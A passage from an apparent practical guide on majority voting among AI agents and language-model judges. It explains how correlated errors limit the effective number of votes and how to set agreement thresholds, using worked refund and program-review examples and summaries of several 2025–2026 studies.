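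Abstention helps by removing weak voters, which can outvote better ones. Karge simulated groups in which half the agents had 75% accuracy and half had 35%, with 19 practice questions each. Groups whose agents could abstain did better than groups in which everyone voted, unless the threshold for voting was so strict that even the more accurate agents rarely qualified.

Karge's theorem assumes two possible answers and independent errors, and the simulations did not involve language models. Its agents also judge themselves on a whole type of question, so an agent that is right 78% of the time overall would pass the test and vote on every question, including the fifth that mislead it. And since the practice questions need known answers, a company that has them could drop the weak agents itself. Rules that weight votes by the agents' confidence, or that favour an answer more popular than the agents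 predicted, are meant to work question by question, but they also need checking against known answers.

### Test a strong reliability claim

Patel and colleagues aim to use voting to reach 3.4 errors per million tasks, the manufacturing standard called Six Sigma, with cheap models that are each wrong 5% of the time. Their system breaks a job into small tasks and gives each one to five agents. If the vote is close, it can bring in more agents, up to thirteen.

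The claim rests on three assumptions:

1. The agents' errors are independent.
2. Each agent is wrong less than half the time.
3. Agents that are wrong do not tend to give the same wrong answer.

Under the first, at least three of five agents are wrong with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

That is 0.116%, or 1,160 errors per million tasks, compared with 50,000 for one agent. The arithmetic is correct. The third assumption would lower the figure further, because three agents that give three different wrong answers don't form a majority.

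Now suppose that every agent gives the same wrong answer on 2% of tasks, and that the agents' other errors are independent. Each agent is still wrong on 5% of tasks overall, so the shared errors can't be detected from individual error rates. The five-agent vote is then wrong on 2.03% of tasks, or about 20,300 per million. With thirteen agents it is wrong on 2.00%, and adding more agents can't reduce the error rate below 2%.

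Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. If the correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, they put the panel's error rate at no more than

(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independence) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that correlation, their formula allows an error rate of up to about 0.5% for five agents, more than four times the 0.11% in their results table, and up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, for thirteen agents. They conclude that the system could meet the standard even with a correlation of about 0.99, but solving the same formula for thirteen agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

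The headline figure is also a calculation. According to an appendix, the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the formula above. For thirteen agents it gives about 1.0 error per million, against a target of 3.4. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that target, the company would have to test it on about 880,000 tasks in a row without an error.

By default, the system accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes and otherwise brings in more agents. Three matching wrong answers out of five reach exactly 60%, so they would win before any extra agent ran. However, Patel and colleagues also describe cases in which a 3–2 vote did bring in more agents.

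They write that voting failed in their own tests only when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the agents had. Agents are likely to be wrong together on such tasks, so the company would do better to rewrite the task or supply the missing knowledge than to pay for eight more votes.

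## Measure how far the agents' errors overlap

A majority vote is less reliable the more often the agents are wrong on the same questions. To measure this overlap in its own agents, a company has to run every agent on every question in a labelled sample, meaning a set of questions whose right answers it knows.

### Work out the effective number of votes

The calculation has four steps:

1. Mark each answer 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so that each agent has a column of errors.
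2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
3. Average the correlations over all the pairs to get *r*.
4. For *n* agents, calculate the effective number of votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If two agents are wrong on *a* and *b* of *N* questions, and both are wrong on *s* of them, their correlation is

(*Ns* − *ab*) / √(*ab*(*N* − *a*)(*N* − *b*))

It is 0 if they share as many errors as chance predicts and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. (The overlap score for programs is this correlation multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests.)

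Suppose three agents answer ten yes-or-no questions about whether a charge is refundable:

| Question | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent is wrong on three questions. A and B share two errors, so their correlation is (20 − 9)/21 = 0.52. A and C share one error, as do B and C, so the correlation for each of those pairs is (10 − 9)/21 = 0.05. The average is 0.21, so the three agents have 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.21) = 2.1 effective votes.

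The formula comes from survey sampling. Ten people on one street tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from them than from ten people scattered across a city. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides their variance by *n*. Averaging *n* correlated ones divides it only by the effective number. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*:

| Mean correlation | 5 agents | 9 agents | 21 agents | Ceiling |
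|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

### Large panels worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes.

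All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number, based on the product of their error rates, would have been 0.04. All nine were right on 290 pairs, compared with about 29 expected under independence. Some of the 51 failures are debatable, because on 22 of them no label had the support of half the people.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulation with the same judges voting independently reached about 94%. On two other collections of sentence pairs, the panel was worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes, and the best judge beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Knowing which judge is best also takes labels.)

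The judges' errors may overlap because some pairs are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed about equally. The mean correlation fell to 0.060, so the difficulty people experience explains little of the overlap. Some pairs may still be hard for models in ways that human disagreement doesn't capture.

Kohli also tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

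Kohli recommends caution when the number of effective votes is less than half the number of judges. That rule penalises larger panels. At the same correlation, a panel of any three of Kohli's nine judges would pass on average, with 1.69 effective votes, while the full panel fails. The company would do better to check how many effective votes each new agent adds. In Kohli's panel, the last four judges together added 0.22.

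A larger panel at Amazon did little better by this measure. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges check statements about products against the products' descriptions. The judges were seven models from different developers, each run with three prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts on the same model and at 0.34 between models. The mean correlation was 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes.

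Yet this panel clearly beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. Using different models also helped more than using different prompts, with three models given one prompt each averaging 91.8% and one model given three prompts averaging 89.9%. However, the scoring favoured the panel, because for 89% of the products the team accepted the existing label without review when the panel's majority agreed with it. The panel could not be marked wrong on those products, but an expert who checked 400 of their labels overturned 12. Allowing for such errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge would probably lose some accuracy too, since it usually votes with the majority.

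Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models as judges on the three collections that Kohli used. By the same formula, the judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes.

Li and colleagues then measured the panel in a way that doesn't require a single right label. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, while the judges split 90%, 10% and 0%. The squared distance between the two splits is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The split among *m* randomly drawn people would have an average squared distance of 0.54/*m* from the full human split, so on this item the panel does as well as about four people (0.54/0.14 ≈ 3.9). Averaged over whole collections, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The researchers project that doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of at most 0.12 people.

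Choosing the members more carefully helped somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges ranked 15th or lower. The right swaps made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A company that tries this should check the chosen panel on fresh questions, because a search over thousands of panels will find some that do well by luck.

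### What the effective number leaves out

Kohli's panel and Amazon's have similar effective numbers of votes, but only Amazon's gained much from voting. The formula for the effective number describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Two voters who break ties at random are only as accurate as one, so an effective number of two, taken literally, would mean no gain from voting. Yet Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, while its average member scored 67.5%.

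Even panels with identical correlations can differ. Here are three more agents on the same ten questions:

| Question | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent is again wrong on three questions. D and E share two errors, and the other two pairs share one each, so the correlations and the 2.1 effective votes are the same as for A, B and C. But the majority of A, B and C is wrong on two questions, while the majority of D, E and F is wrong on four, which makes it less accurate than any of its members. The 
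majorities differ because A, B and C are all wrong on one question, where the third wrong vote doesn't change the result, whereas D, E and F are never all wrong on the same question.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all of them are wrong at once. The paper recommends measuring that rate directly, because no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those questions. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were all wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Its prediction was exact for two models and became less accurate as more were added.

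Whether a question comes with answer options also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 science questions with answer options, and on each question at least one model was right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, they were all wrong on 10. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers were presumably lucky guesses. Refund amounts have no options to guess from, so the company should expect more shared failures than a multiple-choice test would show.

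The all-wrong rate can also be misleading, since D, E and F are never all wrong. The company can run the vote on a labelled sample and compare the majority's accuracy with the best agent's. It can then use the correlations to decide which agents to replace.

### When agents share more errors on bad cases

One average can also hide a difference between two kinds of case. Suppose five agents review programs, and each approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. On good programs their errors are independent. One bad program in five has a flaw that no agent notices, so all five approve it. On the other bad programs, each agent independently approves 12.5%. Rejecting a good program costs the company $1 and accepting a bad one costs $2. For 1,000 programs of each kind, the results are:

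| Approvals required | Good programs rejected | Bad accepted if errors were independent | Cost | Bad accepted in fact | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 163 | $384 | 213 | $484 |
| 4 | 263 | 31 | $325 | 201 | $665 |
| 5 | 672 | 2 | $676 | 200 | $1,072 |

A company should require three approvals, because requiring a fourth rejects 205 more good programs and stops only 12 more bad ones. It would require four if it assumed that the agents' errors were independent.

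Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than a 4–1 vote here because, as with the witnesses at the police line-up, complete agreement may mean that something has misled everyone. All five agents approve 328 good programs and 200 bad ones, so a unanimously approved program is good only 62% of the time. Exactly four agents approve 410 good programs and about one bad one, so a program approved 4–1 is almost always good.

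*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen when errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They assumed that each agent approves when a hidden score passes a cut-off, and estimated the correlation between the agents' scores. This gives higher figures than the correlation between errors, so their results are not directly comparable with Kohli's.

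For open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. The two correlations were much further apart for some pairs, but on average the models showed little of the extreme pattern in the example. Two runs of the same model typically had a correlation close to 1.

Under their model, if each agent is right with probability *p* and the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

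Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, this is 14%. No number of such agents would bring the error rate below that, and one agent alone is wrong 20% of the time.

Li and Hai used half of the cases to choose voting thresholds and the other half to test them. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold according to how serious each of the two mistakes is, while assuming the agents err independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Adding the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two mistakes, which takes far fewer labels than estimating two sets of correlations.

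### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using agents from different companies is the obvious way to reduce shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using the published multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

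Having the same developer raised the rate by about 2 points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On HELM, the rate also rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. The strongest models from different companies therefore tended to share many of their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure compares their agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

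(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models were each right on 80% of four-option questions and their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, the measure rose with accuracy, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

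Faulty answer keys may account for a little of this pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Seven questions out of 12,000 are too few to explain the general pattern, but the company should recheck its own label whenever every agent misses a question.

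Tests from 2026 show that newer models' errors still overlap. Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured a mean error correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. By the formula, the panel is worth 2.0 independent votes on the first and 2.4 on the second. The correlation was only slightly higher between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

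Errors in numerical answers overlap at least as much. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on rough estimation problems correlated at 0.59 between models. At that correlation, 30 answers from different models would be worth 1.65 independent votes. Thirty answers from one model were typically worth 1.08. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

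These studies measure the size of the overlap, but it is less clear whether the overlap still grows with ability. Kohli's results hint that it does. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, while panels of seven judges chosen at random from the nine were worth 2.09 on average.

Choosing a diverse panel of models modestly reduces the number of wrong majority answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored panels on how different the processes behind their models' answers appeared to be, and compared the most diverse panels with other equally capable ones. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, they gave 9.0 per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other panels.

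### How many labelled questions it takes

The company can measure agreement without labels, but not the correlation between errors, because different correlations can produce votes that look the same. Suppose two agents give the same answer to 82% of yes-or-no questions. They could each be right 90% of the time with independent errors, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They could also each be right 70% of the time and be wrong together on 21% of questions, which is an error correlation of 0.57.

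Using the panel's own majority as the answer key makes the problem worse because it hides errors that most of the agents share. In the first table, A, B and C would all count as right on question 1, and only C would count as wrong on question 2, even though it was right. The average correlation would then be −0.18, and the formula would give 4.7 effective votes for three agents. Statistical methods that estimate each agent's accuracy from the votes alone usually assume that errors are independent given the true answer, so they cannot test that assumption.

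The company should label a random sample of all its questions, including the ones the agents agree on. Checking only the split votes would miss every error that all the agents share.

A larger sample gives a more precise measure of the overlap. In this table, the first range is for a panel like Kohli's. The 1,000-question figure is Kohli's 95% interval, and the other two are estimates that assume the uncertainty in the correlation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The next column shows how far the measured correlation between two independent agents could stray from zero by chance. The last column gives the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate when all the agents are wrong together on about 5% of the sample.

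| Labelled questions | Effective votes, nine judges | Correlation of two independent agents | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 to 2.9 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 1% to 17% |
| 200 | 1.9 to 2.5 | −0.14 to 0.14 | 2% to 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.07 to 2.31 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 4% to 7% |

Fifty questions are enough to show that nine such judges provide only as much information as far fewer than nine independent votes. Choosing between two similar agents takes at least several hundred questions.

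Accurate agents need larger samples because they make fewer errors to compare. Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the questions, but if two agents are each wrong on only 2 of 50, their correlation is −0.04 if they share neither error and 0.48 if they share one. A single question then determines whether they look independent or heavily correlated. The company can add difficult questions to collect errors faster, but the results will then describe difficult questions, so it should use only the random sample to estimate how often the vote is wrong.

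## Test whether agreement predicts correctness

The company can use the same labelled sample to check whether answers with stronger agreement are more likely to be right, and then decide which answers it can accept without checking.

### Set the threshold on known answers

The test has five steps:

1. Run the agents on a random sample of questions with known answers.
2. Group the questions by agreement rate.
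3. Calculate how often the leading answer is right in each group.
4. Find the lowest agreement rate at which accepting answers costs less than checking them.
5. Accept new answers at or above that rate, and send the rest to a person or an automatic checker.

Suppose five agents answer 500 refund questions. As before, checking a refund costs $2 and paying a wrong one costs $20.

| Votes for the leading answer | Questions | Leading answer right | Accuracy | Total cost of accepting this group and those above it |
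|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 235 | 94% | $800 |
| 4 | 110 | 90 | 82% | $980 |
| 3 | 80 | 48 | 60% | $1,460 |
| 2 | 60 | 21 | 35% | $2,120 |

Checking all 500 refunds would cost $1,000. The cheapest policy is to accept only the unanimous answers and check the other 250, which costs $800 ($300 for 15 wrong refunds and $500 for checking). Answers with four votes are wrong 18% of the time, and at these costs checking is cheaper than accepting when the error rate is above 10%.

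Even 500 labelled questions are barely enough here. With 15 errors among 250 unanimous answers, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 4% and just under 10%. If the company had labelled 100 questions and found 3 errors among 50 unanimous answers, the range would be 2% to 16%, and it couldn't tell whether accepting unanimous answers was worthwhile.

The company should repeat the test when it changes the agents, the specification or the format of the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best model got 90.5% of multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but a threshold set on multiple-choice questions would be unsafe for questions that need written answers.

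Accuracy doesn't always rise with agreement. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, and collected 64 answers per question from each model. On the questions where Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama 3 8B the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least, so no agreement threshold would make that model's answers safe to accept.

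### Why voting worked in mathematics

Self-consistency means having one model reason through a problem several times, with some randomness, and taking the most common final answer. The name comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), by Wang and colleagues. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting among 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten answers usually gave most of the gain. They also suggested using agreement to estimate a model's uncertainty and using voting to produce better training data.

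Majority voting suits mathematics because different correct methods lead to the same number, while mistakes tend to produce different numbers, like the six wrong refund amounts in the earlier example.

Multiple-choice questions have few possible wrong answers, so a model's mistakes are more likely to agree. In Bahuguna's experiment, voting among 64 answers reduced the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and gives one wrong answer more often, a large vote lowers its accuracy on that question from 10% to about zero. If it answers correctly 50% of the time and splits the rest among three wrong answers, the vote can raise its accuracy from 50%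 to nearly 100%.

### Counting rules that can overturn a majority

When the majority is wrong, a better counting rule might still select the right answer from the minority. One option is to ask voters how confident they are and give confident votes more weight, but this helps only if the voters who are right are more confident than those who are wrong.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, though the capital is Harrisburg. People on both sides were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence didn't change the result. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, because two questions with opposite answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence.

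Their alternative is the surprisingly popular rule. Each person votes and also predicts how others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, work through an example. Say that 80% of people vote yes and expect 95% of others to do the same. The other 20% know about Harrisburg and vote no, but they expect 80% to vote yes, because they know that Philadelphia is the more famous city. The average prediction for yes is

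0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% voted yes, so yes did worse than predicted and no did better. The rule therefore picks no, which is right.

If four of the company's five agents answer $21 and expect 95% agreement, while the fifth has noticed an unusual clause and expects 80% of the agents to miss it, the rule picks the fifth agent's $22. If the fifth agent has instead miscounted and expects only 5% to answer $21, the average prediction for $21 is 77%. That answer got 80% of the votes, more than predicted, so the rule keeps it. The rule can distinguish the two cases only if the fifth agent predicts the others' answers well.

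When people answered 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

Language models may have less to gain from the surprisingly popular rule. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the predictions of others' answers from how models' answers correlated across many questions, rather than asking the models for them. They proved that if the models' errors are independent, the right answer's expected margin is at least as large under majority voting as under this rule.

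### Five rules tested on language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to five open-weight models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. They used 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 each on general facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense) and events after the models' training ended. Each model answered each question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0.

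The researchers compared five counting rules: a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected the answer to be, and the surprisingly popular rule. The table averages their results over the models at a temperature of 1.0, with each model voting only with itself. (The Com2Sense results leave out one model.)

| | Humanity's Last Exam | General facts | Common sense | Future events |
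|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 20% | 72% | 64% | 51% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| Most confident answer | 16% | 72% | 48% | 52% |
| Weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 46% | 51% |
| Weighted by expected popularity | 19% | 72% | 44% | 49% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

No rule consistently beat a single answer, although each used 25 answers per question. Pooling the five models' answers, which gave 125 votes per question, did not consistently help either. The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right.

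The researchers then tested models on questions with no correct answer. They showed them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with scores of up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If all four letters were equally popular, a score of 0.35 would mean choosing the same letter about 51% of the time instead of 25%. The score corrects for each model's preference for certain letters, so these models must have reacted similarly to particular strings. Shared knowledge therefore can't be the only reason models agree, but the experiment doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions comes from these similar reactions.

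Parts of the study support its conclusion only weakly. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were selected because leading models had failed them, which favours questions on which models share mistakes. The study used only 35 of these questions, so the results on them are also imprecise, typically by about 15 points either way. The questions about future events are also a weak test of voting, because the models' individual answers were no more accurate than coin tosses and a vote can't add knowledge that none of the voters have.

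The common-sense results look wrong. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. That is possible only if the right answer lost by fairly narrow margins on most questions. Such close votes should often change when a model answers again, but the leading answer on the common-sense questions changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases, so a scoring error seems more likely.

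The paper also contradicts itself about the surprisingly popular rule. According to the main text, reversing the rule's answers gave 80% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, so the rule was usually wrong. According to an appendix, the rule greatly improved results on that exam and worsened them on general facts. The paper's tables support the main text. But reversing a plain majority vote would have done about as well, so the 80% mostly reflects how the questions were chosen.

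Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for voting, because there is only one wrong answer and all the mistakes coincide. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. They also claim that voting works in mathematics because verifiers, such as proof checkers, filter out wrong answers, but self-consistency improved accuracy without a verifier. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement between different models to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. This method beat a vote among the strong model's own answers on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points, and the paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors.

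On the general-facts questions, which are the fairest test in the study, a majority vote scored about 2 points higher than a single answer. With 100 questions, that gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The result suggests that asking one model the same yes-or-no question 25 times improves accuracy very little, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

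A company may care less about whether voting improves average accuracy than about whether it can safely accept an answer backed by a strong majority. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this with 265,000 answers that 53 runners in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each runner had the models answer GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics questions, with 50 attempts per question.

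The correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and type of question. Agreement was therefore always some evidence, but often weak evidence. These are the results for the science questions, with the last column calculated from the others:

| | Majority right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority right on those | Majority right on the rest |
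|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, reached 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Accepting only those answers would raise accuracy from 48% to just 52%. With GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, the same threshold would raise accuracy from 58% to 72%.

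GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones would answer many more of these questions correctly. Ding also tested newer Claude models on 48 of the science questions, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. There are too few questions to compare the two models with confidence, but high agreement did not guarantee a right answer.

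Some of the agreement had little to do with science. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the order of the options had influenced its choices. Other mistakes were very stable. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who asked, even though the runners wrote their own prompts. (A few of those questions may have had a wrong answer key.)

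Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to find out why wrong answers get so many votes. They simulated independent answers from a model biased towards particular wrong answers on each question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong majorities on the science questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. Much of the agreement therefore came from the model's bias towards particular wrong answers.

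Zhang and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen correct majority answer has a higher agreement rate than a randomly chosen incorrect one 61% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes agreement useful for deciding which answers to check first, but not reliable enough to trust an answer just because the model repeats it.

### Use agreement to filter answers

Agreement can be more useful for deciding which answers to accept than for choosing the answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents with search tools on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The study compared taking a majority of three runs with answering only when all three agreed:

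| | One run | Majority of three | Right when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The majority vote added at most 2 points. Requiring unanimity added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but left about two in five questions or more unanswered. A company that copied the unanimity rule from another model's results and applied it to Gemini would have discarded a third of Gemini's answers and gained almost nothing.

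Mehta suggests that voting helps these agents so little because an early mistake, such as a bad search, sends the rest of a run in the wrong direction. If every run makes that mistake, the wrong answer is unanimous. Filtering works mainly because the runs differ more on hard questions. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, Claude's consistency didn't help predict whether its answers were correct. The filter is still just as useful to a company that can't tell in advance which questions are hard.

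The models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while the consistency of their behaviour did so moderately well.

Faulty scoring can make agreement look like a worse predictor of correctness than it is. On hard questions where a model answered consistently but was marked wrong, about 30% of the answers were right in substance. One agent answered "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The company should read some of its unanimous "errors" before it sets a threshold.

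The person or model that receives the remaining questions also has to be better at answering them. In one of Ding's simulations, smaller models passed low-agreement questions to larger ones. The system got at most 36% of the questions right, while GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40%, because the larger model was no more accurate. But agreement did save money when Ding used it to decide when to stop sampling, because the same error rate took 60% fewer answers.

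The comparison should also include the best single agent. On the Colombian law questions, the best model scored 0.905, against 0.843 for the majority vote of all 15. All 15 were right on only 31% of the questions. On most of the others, some models chose the right answer, but not always enough of them to win the vote. With a panel like this, the company could use the best agent's answers and rely on the other agents only to decide which of those answers to check. It would have to test this method on its labelled sample too.

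### Rescue a correct minority

A checker can correct a wrong majority only if it can recognise or produce the right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how often the right answer was available to choose. Three open-weight models each answered 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was right in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, a checker that only chose among the 16 answers could not have helped.

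Ma and Zhang then had the models try again, and replaced the majority's answer if enough of eight new responses agreed on a different one. Asking the same model to reason again rarely changed anything. Having it write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, the replacements corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and spoiled no correct ones. With a threshold of five, they corrected 2.8 but spoiled 0.7. The company should count both corrected and spoiled answers, because a checker that spoils almost as many as it corrects barely helps.

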